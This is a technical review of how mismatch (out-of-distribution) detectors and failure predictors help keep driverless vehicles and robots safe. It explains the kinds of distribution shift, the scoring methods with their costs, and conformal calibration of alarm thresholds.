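# Detecting training-data mismatch to improve the safety of driverless vehicles and robots

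## Why a mismatch with training data matters for safety

Driverless vehicles and robots depend on machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from recorded examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Such a model tends to work well in situations that resemble its examples and less predictably elsewhere. A camera model that learned from daytime street scenes, for example, may misread the same street at night. No collection of recordings covers everything a vehicle or robot will encounter, so engineers have built additional models that measure how far the current input departs from the recordings. Researchers call these out-of-distribution detectors, or, more plainly, mismatch detectors.

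### Where the learned models sit

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, describes an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. When a car approaches a crossing, its cameras and other sensors record the scene (sense). Perception software identifies what is in the recordings, such as a pedestrian two metres from the kerb (understand). Planning software predicts what the pedestrian and the other traffic might do and picks a course of action (decide). Low-level controllers then work the brakes and steering (act). Learned models are mostly in the middle two stages, and their errors carry through to the later stages. If the perception software misses the pedestrian, the planning software produces a plan that doesn't account for them, and the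 controllers carry out that plan correctly.

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a delivery drone built from separate modules with household robot arms in which a single network turns camera images directly into movements. In both designs, the main model is the learned perception, planning or control model whose safety is at issue, and the mismatch detector works alongside it.

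### What the data cover and what the system is for

The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data a model learned from. Frequency matters because a data set may include snow in only forty images out of a million. Developers have traditionally assumed that a model's inputs will keep coming from this distribution, but moving to a new city can be enough to break that assumption. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), companies still expand driverless services largely city by city, because road layout, traffic rules and the behaviour of other drivers vary, and a driving model that learned by imitating people in one city can bring a higher risk of collision in another.

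Engineers define a separate boundary in writing, called the operational design domain (ODD). It lists the roads, weather, speeds and tasks for which they designed the system. Any claim that the system is safe applies only within those conditions.

Developers are supposed to collect training data that matches the ODD, but the two can differ substantially. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) examined a public dataset of 12,212 synthetic images for training a model to find runways from a landing aircraft. They checked each image against the range of aircraft positions and angles in their ODD, and only 7,868 (about 64%) fell within that range.

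An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training distribution, but how different it must be is a matter of judgement. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network labelled 93.7% of the original test images correctly. As the researchers increased the brightness in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't show at which step the photographs became OOD. A mismatch detector therefore usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for an alarm.

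### Three regions where things go wrong

Hodge and colleagues put the two boundaries on one map and use a traffic-sign reader to illustrate the regions where trouble can arise.

Some situations lie outside the operational design domain (ODD). One example is a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. The developers never claimed that the car could handle such signs. Detecting this case may not require a learned detector, since the car's satellite position and a simple rule are often enough.

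Other situations lie inside the ODD, but the training data barely cover them. A rare European traffic sign, for example, may appear in so few training images that the model never learns it. Mismatch detectors are well suited to finding these situations, and the remedy is usually to add more data.

The difficult cases are inputs that the training data cover but the model still gets wrong. Suppose developers choose the training settings that give the best overall score, but the resulting model has not learned one particular sign. The good overall score hides this gap. An image of that sign may closely resemble images in the training set, so a detector that measures only resemblance may miss it. Hodge and colleagues count such inputs as OOD too, relative to the model. Guérin and colleagues, and later Dario and colleagues, call these cases in-distribution errors, which fits better with using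 OOD to mean inputs unlike the training data.

### Three ways the world can shift

Researchers also sort mismatches by what has changed. The training data reflect how often each input *x* (such as an image) occurs, p(x), how often each right answer *y* (such as "pedestrian") occurs, p(y), and how inputs and answers are related.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens when a car drives into thicker fog than its designers anticipated, because the fog changes how a pedestrian looks but the correct label is still "pedestrian". Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images.

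In a label shift, the proportions of the classes, p(y), change, but the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) gives the example of a driving model that moves to a city with a very different proportion of pedestrians to cars. Robots that inspect factory parts can face the same problem. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) describes how manufacturers short of storage may keep only the images of faulty parts for training, although most parts on the production line are sound. An inspection robot trained on those images would tend to mistake good parts for faulty ones.

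A little arithmetic shows why the mix matters. Suppose a blurred shape is four times as likely to come from a pedestrian as from a post, and those are the only two possibilities. If pedestrians make up one in twenty such objects, the chance that the shape is a pedestrian is about 17%. If they make up one in five, it is 50%. The image is identical in both cities, and the sensible degree of caution is not. A detector that scores one image at a time can easily overlook this kind of shift, which shows up only in a tally over many images. (Hodge and colleagues also draw the arrival of an entirely new class of object as a label shift; many other authors call that novelty or a semantic shift.)

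In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, so p(y|x) changes. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024) gives the example that drivers may turn right at a red light in San Francisco but not in New York City. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions about driving scenes, includes a question only if the correct answer for the same scene would change under the rules of at least one of five other countries. In robots, wear can also cause a concept shift, as Sinha and colleagues note. A drone may use a learned model to predict how it will move after a given command. As its actuators degrade, the same command produces a different motion, and the predictions can become dangerously inaccurate.

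Concept shift is the hardest of these for a mismatch detector that reads only camera images, because the images can stay the same. Engineers have to add other information, such as the vehicle's location or a running comparison between predicted and actual motion. Real changes also tend to combine several kinds of shift. For example, a car imported from the United States to Britain encounters different weather and vehicles, and has to drive on the other side of the road.

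### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Hodge and colleagues use an example from McAllister and colleagues, in which a ground robot learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then enters a building with black ones. The new images are clearly unlike the training data, and many neural networks become highly uncertain about them, but the colour of the ceiling has no bearing on whether the robot hits a chair. A robot that stopped at every such mismatch would be useless and no safer.

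The opposite case, in which a model fails on inputs that look ordinary, is worse. This can happen even when conditions have not changed since training, because a finite data set never represents rare inputs well. Models do not always classify even their own training examples correctly. In experiments by Guérin and colleagues, one network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

Guérin and colleagues distinguish between detecting training-data mismatch and detecting a model's errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct. A perfect mismatch detector would raise an alarm on every input outside the training distribution, while a perfect error monitor would raise one on every input outside the model's scope. Replacing the model with a different network trained on the same data therefore changes which inputs should trigger the error monitor,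 but not which should trigger the mismatch detector.

They then measured how much the two sets differ. Since they knew which test images came from the original source, they could simulate a perfect mismatch detector and count how many of the main model's errors it caught. In 18 tests where the unfamiliar images showed classes of object that the model had no label for, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. It was lower still when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately tampered with. The test images were small photographs, and the exact share depends on how many unfamiliar images the testers mix in, so these figures are not estimates for any vehicle. But because the simulated detector was already perfect, better mismatch detection could not have caught the errors it missed.

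A mismatch detector scores how unlike the training data an input is. A failure predictor is a model trained or calibrated to predict when the main model is about to err, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. A failure predictor more directly targets the errors that can hurt people, but it needs examples of failures to learn from, and in driving or surgery these are rare and dangerous to collect. Developers can start building a mismatch detector with the training data alone.

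Many detectors rely on the main model's own uncertainty or its internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this confuses the model being uncertain with the input being out-of-distribution. A confident prediction also doesn't guarantee that the input resembles the training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look valid and yield a confident prediction even though the internal features the model normally relies on are missing.

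### Alarms, misses and the cost of stopping

A runtime monitor is any component that watches the system in operation and can raise an alarm. It may contain a mismatch detector, a failure predictor or both. The fallback is what the system does after an alarm, which may be to slow down, stop, switch to a simpler controller or ask a person. A false alarm is an alarm raised when none was needed, and a miss is the absence of an alarm when one was needed. The black ceiling therefore produces a false alarm, even though the detector correctly detected that the ceiling was new. The lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it warns of, and it must be long enough for the alarm to be useful.

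Dario and colleagues ran three monitors together on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were absent from the training data. The main model made an error on about 20% of the images. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the ODD. The second, a simple mismatch detector, measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and raised an alarm at extreme values. The third, similar to a failure predictor, compared the main model's internal values for each image with those from its correct detections.

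| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | False alarms (% of all images) |
|---|---|---|
| ODD check | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Mismatch detector | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Check on internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| All three together | 9.7 | 31.1 |

The three monitors mostly caught different errors, which is a good argument for combining them. Even together, they missed about half of the errors and raised false alarms on roughly 39% of the images the main model had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues judge that rate too high for safety-critical use.

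The mismatch detector performed erratically on corrupted images. Under mild random noise, it raised an alarm on almost every image, so it caught all the main model's errors but also rejected nearly everything the model had got right. Under a medium frosted blur, the main model failed on 39% of the images and the detector caught errors on only 6%, presumably because that blur hardly alters the four properties the detector measures. The detector was deliberately crude, and better scoring methods exist, but they still require a choice between missing errors and stopping too often.

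How much a miss or a false alarm matters depends on where the machine is used. Safety engineers start from hazards, which are situations that could cause harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that the same humanoid robot presents quite different hazards in a care home and in a factory. It may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably in a care home, while the people at risk in a factory are more likely to be maintenance staff. Developers therefore write a safety case, which argues from evidence, in a structured way, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

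An unfamiliar input means that the evidence in the safety case may no longer apply. That is a reason for caution even if the input proves harmless and the machine behaves perfectly. Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A component that is right 99% of the time still makes an error every ten seconds, on average, if it processes ten images a second.

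### What engineers can do with a detector

Before release, engineers have three main uses for a mismatch detector:

- They can run it over new recordings to find situations that the training data lack, and then collect more of them.
- They can use its scores to choose tests, putting more effort into conditions where the main model has had little practice.
- They can compare a simulator's output with recordings from the real world, since a large mismatch is a warning that simulated test results may not carry over.

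In operation there are three more:

- The detector can raise an alarm to a driver, a remote operator or another part of the system.
- It can trigger a fallback directly, such as a lower speed or a controlled stop.
- It can mark unusual inputs for storage, so that engineers can review them and retrain the main model.

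## How mismatch detectors score an input

Mismatch detectors differ mainly in where their scores come from. A score may come from the main model's output, from the values inside the main model, or from an extra model that describes the training data. Most of the formulas date from before 2025, and recent systems for cars and robots largely apply them to better features. Whatever the score, engineers often set the alarm threshold using familiar data alone, for example so that 95% of ordinary images pass. (Whether such a threshold comes with any guarantee is a mathematical question in its own right.)

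### Scores from the main model's output

A classifier, such as a network that sorts images into pedestrians, cars and posts, ends with one raw number per class, known as a logit. Write fᵢ(x) for the logit of class i on input x. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The simplest mismatch score is 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x), which is high when even the most likely class has a low probability. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is about 94% and the score is 0.06. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced this score, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The score requires no extra training or storage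 and almost no extra computation.

The typical failure is overconfidence. Exponentials grow quickly, so modest differences between logits produce probabilities near 100%. If the three logits double to 8, 2 and 0, the largest probability rises to 99.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that had learned to read handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. The probabilities were badly wrong, but the score was still somewhat useful for ranking inputs because confidence on real digits tended to be higher. The score can also be low for familiar inputs. A half-hidden shape that could be a pedestrian or a post gets a low probability for both, even if the training data contain many such shapes.

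The energy score tries to recover information that the softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

T is a constant called the temperature. At T = 1, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes, the energy is simply the negative log of the softmax's denominator. Higher energy means a less familiar input. (Many papers report −E, which reverses the direction.)

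The softmax loses the overall level of the logits. An image with logits 12, 2 and 1 and another with logits 6, −4 and −5 get the same largest probability, about 99.99%, because the gaps between their logits are identical. Their energies are about −12 and −6, which reflects the weaker evidence for every class in the second image. Liu and colleagues show the same effect with a network that recognizes ten classes of animals and vehicles. A photograph from the network's own data set had a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number had 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

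Energy also needs no retraining and takes almost no computation. Liu and colleagues argue that it tracks how common an input is in the training data, since training tends to lower the energy of familiar examples. But ordinary training doesn't fix the level of the energy, because adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 without changing the probabilities or the usual training loss. A network can therefore produce large logits, and so low energy, on an unfamiliar input. To address this, Liu and colleagues fine-tune the network using an additional collection of unrelated images, with a penalty that pushes their energies away from those of the training images. This requires the developer to supply examples of unfamiliar inputs.

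The plain version did no better than guessing in four tests when *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a network that labels every pixel of a street image. Softmax and energy scores also require class logits. A planner that outputs a path has none, so its developers need another kind of score.

### Distances between features

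Before its final layer, a network represents each input as a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Each number is called a feature, and the whole list is the input's embedding. A new input is probably unfamiliar if its embedding is far from those of the training data, but it is difficult to decide what counts as far.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the spread of the training data. Let z be the embedding of the new input, μᵢ the average embedding of class i, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within the classes and how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

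D²(x) = minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

For example, if there is one class and two uncorrelated features, with variances 1 and 0.01, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance.

- An input that deviates by 1 along the first feature scores 1²/1 + 0²/0.01 = 1.
- An input that deviates by 1 along the second feature scores 0²/1 + 1²/0.01 = 100.

Both inputs lie at a Euclidean (straight-line) distance of 1 from the average. But the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, so one input is one standard deviation away, which is ordinary, and the other is ten standard deviations away.

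The same arithmetic produces the false alarm over the black ceiling. If every ceiling in the training data is white, a feature that responds to ceiling colour has a tiny variance, so a black ceiling gets a very high score. The formula gives the most weight to the features that varied least in training, whether or not they matter for the task.

Small variances are also hard to estimate, and if there are more features than training examples, the matrix Σ can't be inverted. Engineers often add a small constant to each variance to keep the calculation stable. The choice of constant matters. In the example, adding 0.01 would change the scores from 1 and 100 to about 0.99 and 50.

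The method assumes that the embeddings of each class form a Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in many dimensions) and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues support this by showing that such clouds would lead to a softmax classifier. But other shapes can lead to one too, so a softmax classifier doesn't imply that the embeddings are Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports a standard statistical test that rejected the Gaussian shape for a network's embeddings.

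The published results of the Mahalanobis method also depend heavily on two additions. Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers of the network, and they changed each input slightly to make it look more familiar before scoring it. In one test with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the basic distance caught 55% of them while passing 95% of the familiar ones. With both additions, it caught 96%. Changing the input requires an extra backward calculation through the network for every image, which is a serious drawback in a moving vehicle.

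Sun and colleagues avoid any assumption about shape. They run the network over all the training images once, scale every embedding to length 1, and store the results. For a new input with scaled embedding z, they sort the stored embeddings by distance and take the k-th nearest, z₍ₖ₎. The score is

rₖ(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Suppose the training data contain only images of bright days and dark nights, and their embeddings form two separate clusters. With a single Gaussian centred between the clusters, a dusk image in the gap would score as the most typical. But the image's 50th-nearest neighbour in the training data is far away, so its nearest-neighbour score is high.

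With k = 1, a single odd training image can make a strange input look familiar. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for one set of 50,000 training images. But with that k, if only forty of a million training images show snow, the 50th neighbour of a new snow image can't be another snow image, and the score will tend to be high. That high score is useful before release because it reveals how few snow images the training data has, but on the road it may cause an alarm in every snowfall, including those the main model handles well.

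Sun and colleagues found that raw embeddings from a standard classifier worked poorly until they scaled them. This points to a weakness of every feature-based score. A classifier learns to discard information that doesn't help separate its classes. If it discards the information that distinguishes a new object from familiar ones, the new object's embedding lands among theirs, and no distance formula can recover the difference.

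### Models that describe the training data

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. Its developers train it on the same kind of data as the main model. An image unlike those data should come out badly, so the score is the average squared difference between the n pixel values xᵢ of the original and the values x̂ᵢ of the copy:

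R(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The autoencoder needs no labels, which makes it attractive for large driving data sets, but it is a second network to train, store and run on every image. Its reconstruction error also depends on how much detail an image contains, not only on how familiar the image is. Thick fog has little detail and may be easy to reconstruct even if the training data had no fog, while ordinary foliage has fine texture and may be reconstructed badly every time. Hodge and colleagues report that reconstruction error is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the training distribution, and that adding a Mahalanobis distance on the compressed code improves accuracy. Using reconstruction to detect mismatch goes back at least to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who attached a reconstruction network to their classifier and found that it helped on some tasks but not others.

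A density model estimates how common each kind of input is in the training data, and the score is the negative log of that density. One type, the Gaussian mixture, adds up M Gaussian clouds, each with a weight πₘ, an average μₘ and a covariance Σₘ:

−log p(z) = −log Σₘ πₘ N(z; μₘ, Σₘ)

Here N is the height of a Gaussian at z. A fitting algorithm estimates how strongly each training example belongs to each Gaussian, re-estimates the Gaussians from those assignments, and repeats both steps until the Gaussians barely change. With one Gaussian, the score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. A model with many Gaussians can represent day and night as separate groups without anyone labelling them.

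Fitting full covariances takes a lot of data, so engineers often shrink the embedding first. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) kept only the 128 directions in which the training data varied most, then fitted 32 or 64 clouds. This can discard the directions that best reveal a strange input. In the Mahalanobis example, the input stood out in the direction with variance 0.01, which this method would drop first.

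A normalising flow is a more flexible density model. It is a network g that warps the training embeddings, reversibly, until they look like a standard Gaussian with average 0 and variance 1. The density of an embedding then follows from where it lands and how much g stretches the space around it:

log p(z) = log N(g(z); 0, I) + log |det J(z)|

J is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant measures the stretching. This determinant would be very slow to compute for a general network. The flow that Keser and colleagues use avoids this problem. Each layer splits the embedding into two halves, a and b, then leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b × exp(s(a)) + t(a), where s and t are small networks. Because a is unchanged, the step is easy to reverse, and the log of the determinant is the sum of the values of s(a).

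Density models can be applied directly to images, but Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which deep density models proved unreliable as mismatch detectors. Recent work mostly fits density models to embeddings instead. This makes the detector depend on the features again, and a flow, which is itself a neural network, can also be wrong far from its training data.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

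An ensemble consists of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, or with different designs. On familiar inputs they should agree, because the training data pin down the answer. On unfamiliar inputs, they may extrapolate differently. For M networks with predictions pₘ(x) and average prediction p̄(x), a common score is the variance:

V(x) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖pₘ(x) − p̄(x)‖²

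Suppose five networks put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.128. If all five output 0.5, the average is the same but the variance is zero. The ensemble can therefore distinguish an image on which the networks disagree from one that they all score as ambiguous, which a single softmax probability can't do.

An ensemble requires training M networks and running all of them on each image. Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network, but still runs it several times per image, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time. Ensembles typically fail when networks trained on the same data all make the same mistake with confidence, because the score then stays low. Hodge and colleagues cite research that finds both methods inadequate for most safety-critical uses at run time, though suitable for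 testing before release.

### Embeddings from pretrained vision models

The newest family of detectors applies existing scoring formulas to features from large vision models. These models learn from huge, varied image collections, sometimes with captions, so they are less likely to discard details that a street-scene classifier would ignore. Keser and colleagues passed the main model's training images through each of four such models, including CLIP, which learned to match images with text, and Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in text. They then fitted several scores to the resulting embeddings.

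Their cheapest score compares the direction of a new embedding z with that of the average training embedding z̄:

1 − cos(z, z̄) = 1 − (z · z̄) / (‖z‖ ‖z̄‖)

The alternative is to compare z with every stored embedding and average the similarities, which takes longer as the data set grows. If all the embeddings have length 1, this ranks images in the same order as comparing z with the average embedding. Both methods have the same problem as a single Gaussian, because the average of the day and night embeddings may not resemble either group.

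The choice of score still matters a great deal. With Grounding DINO embeddings, average similarity was only slightly better than guessing at detecting objects that researchers had pasted into street scenes (an AUROC of 0.60), while a normalising flow on the same embeddings reached 0.99. With a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images, the flow missed about a third of the real rain images, although it caught almost every image with artificial drops on the lens.

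Recent systems tend to score an input by distance or density in a learned feature space rather than by the model's outputs. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a Mahalanobis distance inside models that control robot arms, and Advani and colleagues use Gaussian mixtures inside driving models. Older output scores, such as softmax and energy, now appear mainly as baselines.

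### What each score costs to run

The storage figures below assume a million training images, 512 features per image, ten classes and four bytes per number.

| Score | What engineers must train or store | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability, energy | Nothing | A few operations on the logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class averages and one covariance matrix, about 1 MB | A small matrix calculation |
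| k-th nearest neighbour | Every training embedding, about 2 GB | A search through a million embeddings |
| Autoencoder error | A second network | One run of that network |
| Gaussian mixture | Averages and variances of each cloud, about 0.1 MB for 32 clouds | One distance per cloud |
| Normalising flow | A network that works on embeddings | One run of that network |
| Ensemble of five | Four more copies of the main model | Four more runs of the main model |
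| Pretrained embeddings | A large vision model, plus one of the scores above | One run of the vision model, plus the score |

Approximate search software can do the nearest-neighbour search through very large collections in milliseconds, according to Sun and colleagues. Running a large model repeatedly is more likely to be too slow. Seligmann and colleagues compared their method with methods that draw 32 samples from the robot's control model at each step, and none of those ran fast enough for real-time use.

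### Training a model to predict failures

None of these scores uses information about which inputs lead to errors. A supervised failure predictor does, and its developers have to create that information first. They run the finished main model on recordings for which they know the right answer, measure its error on each frame, and choose a cut-off above which a frame counts as a failure. Then they train a second, usually small, network to output the probability q(x) of failure. With y = 1 for a failure and y = 0 otherwise, training minimises the sum over all frames of

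−w y log q(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − q(x))

The weight w is larger when failures are rare, so that the network can't do well by always predicting success. The developers must also keep each drive entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and the network could otherwise do well on the test by memorizing training frames.

The choice of cut-off for failure affects what a predictor learns to detect. Advani and colleagues labelled frames as successes or failures for LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from seven cameras. They matched predicted lanes with real ones and measured the average gap between the two curves in both directions, known as the Chamfer distance. A frame counted as a failure if the mean gap exceeded 0.5 metres. Because the gap can be measured only for matched lanes, a frame in which the network missed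 one lane and drew the others well could count as a success, and a frame with no matches was left out of the data. A predictor trained on these labels is therefore not directly trained to warn of missing lanes.

For VAD, a network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds, they tried several definitions of failure:

- The planned path lay more than 2 metres, on average, from the path the human driver took.
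- The plan would have brought the car within 1 metre of another road user.
- The plan would have touched the road boundary at a moment when the human driver's path did not.

The first definition penalises plans that differ from the human driver's only in speed. At the three-second mark, 79% of plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human, while only 32% were more than a metre to the side. With another label, a difference in heading of more than 10 degrees, predictors could score well just by recognising turns, where heading errors are common. A predictor that received only the driving command (left, right or straight) reached an AUROC of 0.795. Among sharply curved paths, every predictor was close to chance, because none had learned to tell a good turn from a bad one.

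The labels can also miss entire kinds of failure. If the recordings contain no flooded roads, training never adjusts the predictor's output for flooded roads, and q(x) could take any value there. The developers can't fix this by choosing a better cut-off. Retraining the main model also changes which frames it fails on, so they have to relabel the frames.

Supervision helps when the labels fit. Using the same LaneSegNet features, Advani and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.77 with a supervised predictor and 0.73 with a Gaussian mixture. Both figures come from the data set on which LaneSegNet was trained and tested, so they are weak evidence about unfamiliar roads. Advani and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on predicting other vehicles' paths, in which density was better at detecting new scenarios and supervision was better at predicting error, which is a reason to run both.

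### One frame or many, whole scene or single object

A score for one frame reacts immediately, but it can jump because of a passing reflection. The usual cure is a running average, in which sₜ is the current score and α a number between 0 and 1:

s̄ₜ = α s̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) sₜ

Smoothing reduces lead time. With α = 0.9, when a score jumps from 0 to 1, the average takes seven frames to pass 0.5. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost ten metres in that time. Seligmann and colleagues use this value of α for a score that compares a robot's successive plans, because a single change of plan is often harmless. They leave their Mahalanobis distance unsmoothed, and it can detect some failures earlier.

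Longer windows serve another purpose, which is to reveal a gradual change in the mix of inputs. One way is to compare the scores of recent frames with the scores of the training data. If F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

K = maxₛ |F_recent(s) − F_training(s)|

Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot must notice at once, with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot. A detector should therefore use a shorter time window in the warehouse than on the farm. They also describe a mismatch detector for ships in which a simulated copy of the vessel predicts its next state, and an autoencoder scores that prediction before the ship reaches that state.

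Engineers must also decide how much of the image a score should cover. If a strange object covers a thousand pixels of a million-pixel image, and its reconstruction error is 100 times the normal level, the average error over the image rises by only about 10%. A local score avoids this dilution. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) describes a nearest-neighbour detector that scores each location in a street image separately and arranges the scores as a map, so that a small object on the road can stand out. This requires many searches per frame instead of one. Taking the highest local score instead of the average can also keep a small object visible, but one noisy patch can then set off a false alarm.

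Local scores can miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements. For example, the training data may include pedestrians and motorways but no pedestrians on motorways. Detecting this combination requires a score that covers the wider scene.

### Built into the main model or separate from it

Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which use the main model's workings, from wrappers, which are second algorithms placed around the main model. The softmax and energy scores are filters, and an autoencoder that runs alongside a pedestrian detector is a wrapper. A filter needs little extra computation because it reuses the main model's computation. But its quality depends on the main model, including what that model fails to detect. Whenever developers retrain the main model, they also have to recheck the thresholds and recompute any stored averages or embeddings.

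A wrapper that computes its own features can detect something the main model has discarded. The detector built by Keser and colleagues needs only the camera image and the main model's training images, so it works even when a supplier keeps the network secret. Retraining the main model doesn't require a new detector unless the training data change too.

An independent detector requires the computing power for a second large network. Because it has no access to the main model, it also has no information about which differences affect that model, so it is more likely to raise alarms over harmless differences and to miss errors on ordinary inputs. The detector and the main model are not fully independent if they share a camera, since neither can respond to a cyclist outside the camera's field of view.

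Reading a model's internal features may help less than engineers expect. Advani and colleagues trained one failure predictor on VAD's internal planning features and another on the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path, which are all visible from outside the model. The outside information better predicted large departures from the human driver's path, with an AUROC of 0.924 against 0.868, and adding the internal features to it brought no clear gain. Part of this advantage is expected, because the planned path helps define that kind of failure. But the outside information also better predicted contact with the road boundary, where the label depends on map data that the predictor never received. The experiment covers only two driving models on recorded data, and a more elaborate predictor might extract more from the internal features. Still, the results suggest that developers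 should first try a predictor that uses only the main model's outputs and the vehicle's motion, then measure how much the internal features improve it.

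## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee

If engineers set a threshold that 95% of their familiar images pass, the share of next month's familiar images that pass may be lower. A method called conformal calibration can guarantee a 95% chance that a new familiar image will pass, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the images used to set the threshold. This guarantee limits only false alarms, where the system flags a familiar input as unfamiliar. Limiting misses, where it accepts an unfamiliar input, requires assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and those are much harder to justify.

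### A bound on false alarms

Engineers first set aside n familiar cases that they did not use for training, and compute the mismatch score of each. For a new input, they then calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p is at most e, a false-alarm rate that the engineers choose in advance. With n = 199 and e = 0.05, the alarm sounds when at most 9 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, because (1 + 9)/200 = 0.05. Any score formula works because only the order of the scores matters.

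The proof works by counting. Add the new score to the 199 calibration scores and rank all 200 from highest to lowest. Suppose the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 200 cases is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to land in any of the 200 places. An alarm requires one of the top 10 places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. (Ties can only make an alarm less likely.) The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, and n doesn't have to be large. But p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so with 199 calibration cases and e below 0.005, the detector would never raise an alarm.

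The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all familiar inputs, and it can hide large differences between conditions. If 80% of ordinary driving happens by day with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 20% happens at night with a rate of 17%, the overall rate is still 5%. The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. For any one set of 199 independent cases, the true rate typically differs from 5% by a percentage point or two.

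This calculation uses only familiar inputs, so it can't limit how many unfamiliar ones the detector misses. If the score were a random number unrelated to the image, the false-alarm rate would still be 5%, as the proof requires, but the detector would miss 95% of the dangerous inputs.

### Frames from the same drive

Developers usually assume that all training, test and operating data are independent draws from one distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, but driving video violates both. At ten frames a second, 199 successive frames cover about 20 seconds of one road, and their scores will be nearly identical. The first frame from another road may score higher than all of them, even if the main model has seen thousands of similar roads. The orderings are no longer equally likely, because frames from the same drive tend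 to rank close together. On the new road, the false-alarm rate could be close to zero or close to 100%.

Engineers can partly fix this by taking one random frame from each of 199 separate drives. The 5% false-alarm rate then holds for a random frame from a new drive, provided that drive comes from the same mix. The false alarms may still cluster. An average of 5% could mean occasional false alarms on every drive, or constant false alarms on one drive in twenty and none on the rest.

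A stricter option is to treat each whole drive as one case and use its highest score. With 199 calibration drives, at most 5% of ordinary drives will then contain any false alarms. This requires a much higher threshold, so the detector will probably miss more mismatches.

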